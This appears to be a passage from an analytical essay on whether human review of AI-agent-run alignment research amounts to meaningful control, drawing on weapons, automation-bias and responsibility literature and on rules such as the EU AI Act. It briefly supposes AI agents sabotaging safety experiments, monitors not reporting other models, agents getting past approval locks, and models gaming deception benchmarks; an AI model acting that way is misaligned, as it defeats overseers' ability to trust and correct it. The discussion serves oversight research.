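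Holland Michel proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and pays attention to the wider context as well as the screen. They also monitor their own thinking, so they notice when they are too tired to decide well or lack the information to decide at all. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive, trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. He calls this standard "measurable".

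The word "mindful" does supply the missing duty, but that duty is harder to check than Holland Michel suggests. Suppose a reviewer gives each finding 12 minutes of full attention and still misses 85% of the flaws, because finding them would require rerunning code. Holland Michel could answer that a mindful reviewer would recognise this and refuse to sign, since he holds that nobody can rush a mindful act. That would improve on nominal review. But "mindful" leaves open how many minutes are enough, and an auditor who arrives three months later can see how long a file stayed open but not whether the reviewer was paying attention.

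Holland Michel also mentions a similar proposal by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, who would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human deliberation". Deliberation is somewhat easier to check because it can leave a written argument. An auditor could ask whether the reviewer considered other explanations of a result and why she rejected them. But a reviewer could have an AI system write the argument, and even if she deliberated sincerely and at length, her manager could ignore her conclusion. The proposal also keeps the word "meaningful" without specifying how much deliberation would qualify.

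A compulsory step in the procedure is the easiest thing to check. Holland Michel gives the example of an interface that won't let a user approve an attack until they have confirmed through other sources that no civilians are near the target. Designers call this cognitive forcing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. A laboratory could require reviewers to record a verdict on the method and the raw results before they see the agents' conclusion. Timestamps would show whether they had done so, and an auditor could see how often the agents' conclusion changed the reviewers' minds.

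### Certifying the system instead of watching it

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks people often try to exercise control at the worst possible moment. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes how American fighters patrolling northern Iraq in 1994 shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know they were there. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. People were involved at every stage, but they were short of time and information.

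Her alternative is "meaningful human certification". Before an attack, a senior decision-maker certifies the legitimacy of a target and the conditions under which forces may attack it. Separately, the makers and buyers of an autonomous weapon use rigorous tests to certify that it identifies targets and responds to events better than people would in similar circumstances. Cummings thought that a Tomahawk missile met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not, and she didn't expect them to in the near future.

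Cummings's kind of certificate would require the invented laboratory to test its research system on findings whose flaws it already knew, and to show that the system let through fewer errors than human researchers do. An outsider could rerun the test and prove the certificate wrong. A certificate confirming only that a human was present would be easier to obtain. The laboratory could truthfully certify that a person signed all 400 findings, but this would be evidence only of involvement.

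Certification can fail as well. In 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. Cummings thinks the case at least shows a clear line of accountability, but she also concedes that engineers do not know how to test for every error that systems of this kind might make in unforeseen conditions. The problem is worse in research, because a useful study usually looks for something that nobody has tested before, so certification based on earlier questions is weak evidence of how a system will handle new ones.

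### Putting a number on human influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to calculate a human's share in an outcome. They call this share causal responsibility, to separate it from blame and from the duties attached to a job. Their formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether a weapon fires. Y is everything the automation contributes, including its data, its analysis and the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that never varies has none. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. The model attributes all of this remaining uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means the automation's contribution fully determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means the outcome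 is independent of it.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simulated weapon. An automated module classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator with some information of their own makes the final decision. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the module is and cares about the same errors as its designers. Even so, the operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the module is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. When the module is more than three times as good, the operator's responsibility is close to zero, because the operator can overrule the module but seldom has a good reason to.

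They also find that it makes no difference whether the human must authorise each attack or can only veto it, because both arrangements carry the same information. That result depends on the model's ignoring time, and the difference would surely matter to a person with four seconds to cast a veto. Their main conclusion, which doesn't depend on this result, is that policies calling broadly for a human in the loop or for meaningful human control are "misleading", because a person can hold a major role and contribute very little.

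The formula also misleads when applied to the invented laboratory. The agents recommend adopting every finding they submit, so if Y contains only that recommendation, knowing it removes no uncertainty about what the reviewers will do. H(Z | Y) therefore equals H(Z), and the score is 1. By this measure the reviewers are fully responsible for the outcomes, although they changed 2.4% of them. A reviewer who rejected 2.4% of findings by lottery would also score 1. A reviewer who signed everything would have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

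A ratio hides the size of its parts. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) recognises this problem in a related measure and recommends reporting the numerator and denominator as well as the ratio. Here both are about 0.16 bits, out of a possible 1. Even this figure overstates the reviewers' contribution, because entropy also counts their mistakes. There are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether any given finding is flawed, and the reviewers' verdict removes about 0.03 bits, or 6%.

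The formula can also err in the other direction, by understating a reviewer's influence. In its full form, it accounts for all the data that the automation gathered. Suppose a reviewer reads the agents' log, spots a data leak that the agents overlooked and rejects the finding. If she would always reject such a log, the log determines the outcome and her measured influence is zero. This is awkward for automated research, where a reviewer may have little evidence except what the agents recorded.

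The model is more useful when the system's advice varies. If a monitoring program recommends rejecting 30 findings and accepting 370, and the reviewers follow it every time, they correctly score 0. Douer and Meyer caution that the calculation also assumes stable behaviour, so a laboratory would have to repeat it whenever the agents or the reviewers changed. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with people's measured share in decisions and with how responsible they felt. A laboratory could also ask its reviewers how responsible they feel, since people who believe they are in control may not ask for more time.

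Entropy can't be used to assess a single bad approval, because one event has no distribution. For such cases, the 2023 paper measures how far the person's own observations moved their beliefs from what the system's information alone would suggest. The score is zero if the observations did not change their beliefs. Investigators seldom know what someone believed, so Douer and Meyer also measure how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. They have in mind cases like UBS, a Swiss bank that lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk system. Whether it was reasonable to ignore the warning depends partly on how often such systems raise false alarms.

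### What happens when people check machines

Governments have relied on people to check algorithms for years. Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world to see what governments expect of these people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having a person sign off. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the human should be able to overrule the algorithm, should understand it and should not rely on it too heavily.

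Green then compared these expectations with published research. People can usually overrule an algorithm already, but most studies find that they do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and so detain more people. Explaining an algorithm's output does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust it more when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

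Green concludes that policies of this kind give a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. He reviews a broad set of studies but doesn't pool their results, and most of the studies concern predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He also reports a contrary case from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so people can evidently do this job in some conditions. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that its form of human oversight works and then get public approval. Under a similar rule, a laboratory would have to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it could rely on them.

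One of Green's examples tests the machine's influence. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. As Green points out, a program that can never change a sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences raises the concerns the court hoped discretion would settle. A reviewer who could never change what happens to a finding would be equally useless.

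Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a medical experiment shows how strongly it can affect experts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023) describes how 27 radiologists rated breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten scans came with correct suggestions, but the researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong for twelve of the next forty. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. They could at least look at the scans themselves, whereas a reviewer with 12 minutes may see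 only the agents' summary of an experiment.

Time pressure is worst in military targeting. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (Schwarz) describes systems that suggest a target within seconds and let the operator act on it with a mouse click. One US Army programme aims to find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews can by hand. There are few reliable figures for how long people spend checking what such machines suggest. The best-known figure comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine article that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked as a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army disputes the account and says that its analysts examine targets independently.

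Abraham also reports that officers had checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then authorised its wider use. The error rate was the same as the invented laboratory's, and the sample was much larger, but the check led to adoption instead of a halt. If the account is accurate, the officers learned how often the system was wrong, but this did not make the people it wrongly marked any safer.

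When such a system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the machine's reputation. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

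The operators did influence the outcome, since shutting off the pumps made things worse. But they lacked the information to do better, and the people who had designed the control room and put off repairs were responsible for that. Elish works from a few well-known accidents, so she shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. The reviewer clearly faces this risk. If one of the 34 flawed findings later damages a model, the record will contain her signature but probably not the decision to give her 12 minutes.

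### When few rejections are good news

A low figure for human influence may mean that the agents do good work and reviewers find little to reject. Review can still be useful in that case, just as lift inspections are useful even though most lifts pass.

The reply is correct, and a comparison shows why the rejection rate alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose a second laboratory's agents also produce 400 findings a week, but only 8 are flawed. Its reviewers catch 75% of flaws and wrongly reject 1% of sound findings, so they reject 6 flawed findings and about 4 sound ones. Their rejection rate is therefore about 2.5%, almost the same as at the first laboratory, but they let through only 2 flawed findings a week, compared with 34 at the first.

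Green describes some European guidance on automated decisions that would treat the two alike, because it counts a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Such a rule would penalise the second laboratory for having good agents. It would also give reviewers a reason to reject a few findings for show, which would raise their measured influence while making the results worse.

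The difference between the laboratories is that reviewers catch 15% of flawed findings at the first and 75% at the second. Estimating that rate requires a way to identify flawed findings without relying on the original review. One way is to have other people spend two hours studying each of 40 randomly chosen approved findings. If they catch 80% of flaws, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one at the first laboratory and about a 15% chance at the second, ignoring false alarms.

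The rejection rate also becomes informative when the quality of the research changes. If a new version of the agents produced 80 flawed findings a week, rejections at the first laboratory would rise from about 10 to 15. At the second they would rise to 63. Reviewers who respond as strongly as those at the second laboratory could have very little influence in an ordinary week but a great deal when many more findings are flawed.

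How the laboratory chooses findings for a second look affects what it can learn. By reviewing the few flagged transcripts that reach people at Anthropic, researchers can estimate how often the flags are right, but to estimate how much the flags miss, they need a random sample that includes unflagged work.

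## Whether the philosophical definition rules out nominal review

Catch rates and random samples can show how much difference a reviewer makes, but not whether control has to come from a reviewer at all. The most developed answer comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to human reasons (the tracking condition) and that its outcomes must be traceable to people (the tracing condition). They discuss weapons and cars, so applying the conditions to a laboratory takes some interpretation.

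### From free will to machines

The conditions come from a debate about free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza asked what makes people responsible for their actions if every action has causes. They answered that the process by which a person decides must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic may know that she should go out and help someone in the street but stay indoors out of fear, so her behaviour does not respond to a reason she accepts. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose that method, but someone who has been brainwashed did not choose the way they make decisions.

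Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account by counting machines as part of the decision process. They treat a weapon, its software and its crew as parts of one mechanism through which people act, and apply the two requirements to the whole mechanism.

The tracking condition borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. The paper's example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

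A system under control has to track both the relevant facts and what the relevant people would want done about them. In a laboratory, this would mean that the review process would reject a finding if it were flawed and adopt it if it were sound. Tracking depends on how the whole process responds when the facts change, rather than on a reviewer's influence, so it doesn't matter who or what notices the change. The laboratory must also be able to demonstrate and verify that the process responds this way, and an absence of visible failures would not be enough. It would presumably have to test the process with findings it already knew were flawed.

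### Who has to understand the system

Tracing starts from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups. They require at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame that person for those effects.

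It matters that one person meets both requirements. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is then in control, even though everyone means well. The same could easily happen in a laboratory. The engineers might know which errors their monitoring software misses but assume that reviewers catch them, while the reviewers accept responsibility for the findings but assume that the software has already caught the errors.

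The wording has a weak point, because it only requires the person to be "in the position to understand" these things. The chair of the weapons talks made the same concession. A comprehension audit would check whether the person actually understands them.

Neither condition mentions an operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control an outcome from a distance and through decisions made long before, so they reject some scholars' view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. People can even exercise control by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if planners gave it a separate lane. A laboratory could do something similar by limiting its agents to questions for which it has trustworthy tests.

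Good procedures are not enough either. One proposal held that commanders keep control of autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a general would have to judge, among other things, how robust the weapon's software was and how well its operators were trained, and that having an official duty to make these judgments doesn't give anyone the ability to make them. Likewise, a laboratory could not meet the tracing condition just by putting someone's name on an organisation chart.

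Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim that they are sufficient together. The definition therefore rules out nominal review if such review always fails at least one condition.

### What the definition would ask of a laboratory

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. Its examples are self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants.

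The system needs an explicit domain of use, with both moral and technical limits. A laboratory would write down which research its agents may do alone and build those limits into the software. It might allow experiments on small models, for example, but not changes to the training of its main product.

People and AI systems also need compatible ideas of the task and of each other's limits. An employer's definition of "teamwork" may differ from the one a hiring program uses. A similar mismatch could arise over "deception" in a laboratory if a model's score improved because it had learned to recognise the benchmark, while the researchers believed that it lied less. Reviewers would also have to know which errors the monitors tend to miss.

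A person's responsibility must not exceed their authority, and their authority must not exceed their ability:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes having enough time and information. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on the software's recommendations, and so has authority without the ability to use it. This property comes closest to describing nominal review. Under it, a laboratory could not make a reviewer responsible for a finding she had 12 minutes to check unless 12 minutes was enough.

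Finally, the AI's actions must be linked to the decisions of people who knew at the time that they were responsible. For each finding it adopted, a laboratory would record who chose the benchmarks, who set the limits and who decided to use the result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws nine principles from work on weapons, driving and healthcare. Two are tracking and tracing. The table shows what the other seven might mean in a laboratory.

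| Principle | What a laboratory might do |
|---|---|
| Distinguish close from distant control | List who can act during a run and who shapes it from outside, such as managers and regulators |
| Consider the system as a whole | Examine agents, monitors, reviewers and release decisions together |
| Use the concept for both design and evaluation | Check for control before a pipeline starts and again while it is running |
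| Keep updating people and machines | Change the monitors and retrain the reviewers when an error comes to light |
| Involve a broad range of stakeholders | Ask people outside the research team which errors matter most |
| Make joint work explicit | State which checks belong to software and which to a person |
| Build in redundancy | Add a second check that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first |

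A laboratory could go a long way towards meeting these principles even if its reviewers read nothing, and it might even list those reviewers as its redundancy. An evaluation that planted flaws in the work under review would expose them. But that would test tracking, which Calvert concedes is harder to capture in his framework than tracing.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who proposed setting the level of control according to the features of the mission, distinguish meaningful from perfunctory control by three functions that the human serves. They require all three in every case.

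The human must act as a fail-safe, preventing harm when the machine goes wrong. People are useful here because they make different mistakes from machines. Image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person is unlikely to make. The human must also be someone whom others can fairly hold accountable. A commander who could not have foreseen what a weapon would do has an excuse, and so does a reviewer who could not have found the flaw in the time she had. Finally, people must make the decisions that affect anyone's life, physical integrity or property. Most alignment experiments involve no such decision, though releasing a model based on an experiment's results may.

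A nominal reviewer performs none of these functions, so this test excludes her more directly than tracking and tracing do. Amoroso and Tamburrini are also wary of arrangements in which a person can only veto a machine's decisions. They hold that this worsens automation bias and that supervision becomes perfunctory as machines get faster.

### The reviewer who signs everything

Suppose a reviewer at the laboratory with 400 findings a week stops reading them and signs them all. Her signature no longer separates flawed findings from sound ones, so her step tracks nothing. But the tracking condition applies to the whole system. If hers was the only check on the agents' work, the laboratory fails the condition. If automated monitors would have stopped most of the flawed findings, the laboratory may meet it even though her signature makes no difference.

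The tracing condition does not depend on the reviewer either. She does not understand the findings or how the agents produced them, but an engineer who built the pipeline might, and the condition requires only one such person. A laboratory could therefore meet both conditions with a reviewer who reads nothing. The rule about ability and authority is stricter because it applies to each person. It would require the laboratory to give her more time or stop holding her responsible for the findings.

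A reviewer who had two hours for every finding but read none of them is a harder case. She has the ability and the authority, and she is in a position to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people in the chain should be motivated as well as able to prevent bad outcomes, and on that stricter reading she fails. Without the motivation requirement, she meets the tracing condition, which then only identifies her as the person to blame while the flawed findings go through.

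All this assumes that the relevant reasons are those of the researchers, who want to keep flawed findings away from their models. If the relevant reasons were those of a manager who only wanted a signature to show an auditor, a process that signed everything would track them perfectly.

### The pipeline with no reviewer

Now suppose the laboratory has no human reviewer. An automated pipeline reruns the agents' code, looks for leaked test data and repeats each experiment on a fresh benchmark. The researchers wrote down their reasons for rejecting a finding and based the checks on those reasons. They then tested the pipeline by planting several hundred flaws, and it caught 95% of them. Two engineers understand how the pipeline works and accept responsibility for whatever it lets through.

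This laboratory meets both conditions. The relevant reasons are again the researchers', and the pipeline responds to those reasons even though no researcher is present. If real flaws resemble the planted ones, about two of the 40 flawed findings would get through each week, compared with 34 when reviewers gave each finding 12 minutes. Most people who worry about nominal review would probably prefer this laboratory, even though it could not truthfully claim that a human had reviewed anything.

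The laboratory could still lose control without anyone noticing. The pipeline might detect planted flaws by some feature that real ones lack, just as the program for recognising wolves relied on snow. A new line of research might also produce errors that nobody had thought to plant. And if both engineers left and their successors treated the pipeline as a black box, the laboratory would fail the tracing condition even though the software had not changed.

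Other versions of the definition are stricter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation, so somebody would need the skill and authority to stop the pipeline or reverse its decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a human fail-safe. Nobody performs that function when a reviewer signs without reading or when the pipeline runs without review, so their test excludes both, although the pipeline lets far fewer errors through.

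### The overruled veto

In the last case, a reviewer spends two days reviewing a method that seems to reduce deception. She shows that test data leaked into the training data and that the improvement disappears without the leak, so she rejects the finding. A manager reads her report, understands it and adopts the finding anyway, because the next model is due on Friday.

The laboratory easily meets the tracing condition, since the outcome can be traced directly to a manager who understood the problem and knew the decision was his. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, because the process followed the manager's reasons exactly and ignored the reviewer's.

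Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case in which a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon did what the commander wanted and the commander is plainly culpable. They accept this result because they think a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

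By the same reasoning, the manager had meaningful human control over the finding, because a human made the decision. But the reviewer had no authority to change what happened, and lacking that authority is one of the things that make a review nominal. So the original definition, as its authors apply it, does not exclude this kind of nominal review.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, offers a solution by separating two kinds of reason that tracking could involve. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, since the theories of responsibility behind it do. Addicts have plenty of motivating reasons but lack the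 ability to respond to good reasons for stopping.

On this reading, the leaked data counted against the finding whatever the manager wanted, so the process failed the tracking condition. But tracking can then no longer show who was responsible, because a reason for anyone to reject the finding isn't any particular person's reason. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat all reasons this way. Veluwenkamp therefore prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible. Applied to the veto, this approach implies that the process went wrong because it ignored a good reason, and that the manager is answerable for it. Most people would probably describe the case the same way.

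But somebody then has to decide which reasons are good. The manager could argue that delay has drawbacks too, for instance if the new model fixes other faults that are harming users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should serve.

### How much tracking is enough

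The definition improves on the bare phrase because it explains why a signature is not control and gives investigators a question to answer, which is whether the outcome would have been different if the finding had been flawed. But it sets no threshold for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond on a "sufficient" number of occasions and say the level depends on the context. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat their properties as matters of degree and say that deciding how much is enough would generally require studying the particular situation thoroughly.

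In Veluwenkamp's summary of Fischer and Ravizza, whose philosophy underlies the definition, a responsible person's decision process recognises the relevant reasons in many circumstances and acts on them in some. A review that catches 15% of flaws probably doesn't recognise them in "many" circumstances, while one that catches 75% does, and anything in between is arguable. "Some" requires very little, since a laboratory that respected one well-founded veto and overruled nine would meet the condition. A laboratory that is about to train a model on a finding needs a more demanding standard than Fischer and Ravizza did, because they wanted to separate ordinary adults from people acting under hypnosis or an irresistible craving.

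### Whether the definition is too permissive

A laboratory that applied the definition literally could dismiss all its reviewers, as long as its pipeline responded to the right reasons and one engineer understood it. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise a similar objection to a different proposal, the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. They call this view overly permissive because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. Circumstances can change while the weapon searches, and people who have already made all their decisions cannot fulfil the state's continuing duty to civilians. A similar problem could arise in research if agents started making a new kind of error months after the designers had finished.

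Defenders reply that control belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Calvert includes designers, trainers, regulators and the public, who can all change a system from a distance. He also counts the certification that Cummings proposed as an alternative, since the certifier is a human in the chain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point to aviation, where a pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics and may be blameless if one of them fails. People still consider an aircraft to be under control when its pilot has not inspected the engines.

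This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that control always needs a reviewer. It also partly addresses the worry about new errors, because people who can change a system from a distance can correct it after launch if somebody is still looking for errors. But a wider arrangement makes it easier to find some human whose decision shaped the outcome, and Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that there is always one. The tracing condition makes it harder to count just any such person as being in control, because it requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Calvert also repeats a point from Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, that trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control.

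The laboratory could still keep the reviewer who signs everything and rely on the engineer to satisfy the tracing condition. The reviewer's signature would not count as control under the definition, but the two conditions would not stop the laboratory from displaying it, and an outsider who saw "human-reviewed" would draw the wrong conclusion. A rule based on the definition would have to close this gap, for example by requiring the laboratory to state which person or check would have stopped each finding if it had been flawed.

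## What approval, oversight and control mean in rules for automated AI research

Such a rule would have to fit with existing wording. Scientists, AI companies and the European Union have described the part people should play in AI research or in AI systems generally. They mostly write of "approval", "direction", "supervision" or "oversight", whereas diplomats wrote of "control". One way to compare these words is to ask whether a reviewer who signs a result without reading it would meet each requirement.

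### Approval in the Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. A March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced a list of "red lines" for AI development. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

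The red line probably applies to some automated alignment research. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which is at least close to an AI system creating one more capable than itself. People had set up and authorised the run, so the study seems not to have crossed the line.

The word "explicit" rules out silence and default settings, but someone who signs something without reading it would still have explicitly approved it. "Assistance" appears to require more, but supplying the computing power counts as assistance.

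The strictest part of the red line is that the system must be *unable* to proceed alone. A laboratory that told its agents to wait for permission would not comply if they could go ahead anyway, so it would need some kind of lock. An outsider could test this technical requirement by trying to get an agent past the lock. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. But a lock only makes the human's approval necessary, and doesn't give her judgement any influence.

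### From approving to understanding

A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Their phrase resembles "meaningful human control", the term from the weapons debate, but they used it to describe a missing definition and did not propose it as a rule.

Clymer and colleagues' own recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policy. The first is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. They say a company reaches that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and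 researchers. We can't tell whether Anthropic has reached it from the company's figure for the share of work that Claude leads.

The main reason for the recommendation is the risk of sabotage. An agent with goals of its own could falsify a safety experiment or put bugs in the code, and a monitoring model could fail to report what another model had done. Developers should therefore "not only know the facts" of how they build their models but fully understand them. For instance, a developer who understands a deception test knows not only that it found no deception in a model, but also what kinds of deception it would have missed.

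Someone who signed without reading would clearly fail this requirement, and so would someone who relied on a summary. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. In the August study, Claude monitors approved each method before it ran. A laboratory that wanted to use AI monitors to approve a method for its main product would first have to show that the monitors were trustworthy, and an error rate measured by another copy of the same model would be weak evidence of that.

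The recommendation refers to "developers", which are companies, so it doesn't specify which person must have the required understanding. One engineer might understand the training and another the tests, without anyone noticing that the tests don't cover what the training changed. The tracing condition is stricter on this point because a single person has to meet it.

It is also hard to know in advance which details are safety-critical. A leak of test data in one of 1,601 small experiments hardly matters until the laboratory decides to adopt the method tested in that experiment. It would be sensible to apply the requirement at that point, when people need to understand only one method.

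Understanding also doesn't give anyone the power to stop anything. A company could understand that its evidence was poor, train the model anyway and still satisfy the first recommendation. The paper replaces approval, which can be given without any knowledge, with a requirement to understand. A good rule would presumably require both. However, Clymer and colleagues did not write their text as a rule. They describe their thresholds as non-binding communication tools.

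### Leading, supervising and directing

Companies describe their research in looser terms. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development relies on a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is an American database that breaks jobs down into tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous).

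The human does less as the rating rises. At level 2, the human reviews everything. At level 3, the AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Level 5 means little or no human involvement.

Someone who signs without reading gives approval but doesn't supervise or correct anything, so an accurate rating for the task would be close to 5. But a grader who relied on records might see the signature and give it a 4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic bases its measurement on internal work records, including Slack messages. Messages can reveal a good deal about whether someone engaged with the work, but review could still become nominal across a whole team without the task's rating ever rising to 5.

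Mint says that a human supervises at Anthropic's version of level 4, but doesn't mention correcting or approving. This may just be a shortened account of the same definition. If Anthropic did drop correcting and approving, a task could count as led by Claude and supervised by a human even though nobody approved the result.

Epoch AI's scale describes work and imposes no duties. Epoch AI designed it to help forecast automation and calls its ratings quite subjective. At level 4, "supervises" describes what people usually do. A legislator who borrowed the scale would have to make supervision a duty and specify how much is enough.

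OpenAI describes its automated research intern as working under human direction. A person directs research at the start, by choosing the question and explaining what is wanted. Direction doesn't require that person to read the answer, or even to sign off on it unread. The phrase is at least not misleading, since it doesn't imply that anyone checks the results. The guided runs in the August study showed that how much direction matters is a separate question.

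In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed requiring safety cases before training the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Human judgement would be better used here than in signing off each finding, because people would have to set out their argument before the expensive training began, and someone else could check it for flaws. But if an AI agent drafted the safety case and an executive signed it unread, the laboratory would still have a safety case. Whether that was enough would depend on whether anyone had to defend the argument in person, and whether a reader who found it unconvincing could stop the training.

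### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal provision on human oversight of AI. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Makers must enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

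The Act's list is more definite than "meaningful human control", and it covers most of what a nominal reviewer lacks. Manheim and Homewood (2025) still complain in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the Act assumes oversight works without clearly defining what it requires, and that standards bodies must now supply the definition. That is a little harsh given the length of the list, but nearly every item requires only that people be able to do something, not that they do it. A trained operator with full authority over the system, a clear display and a working stop button can still approve everything without reading it.

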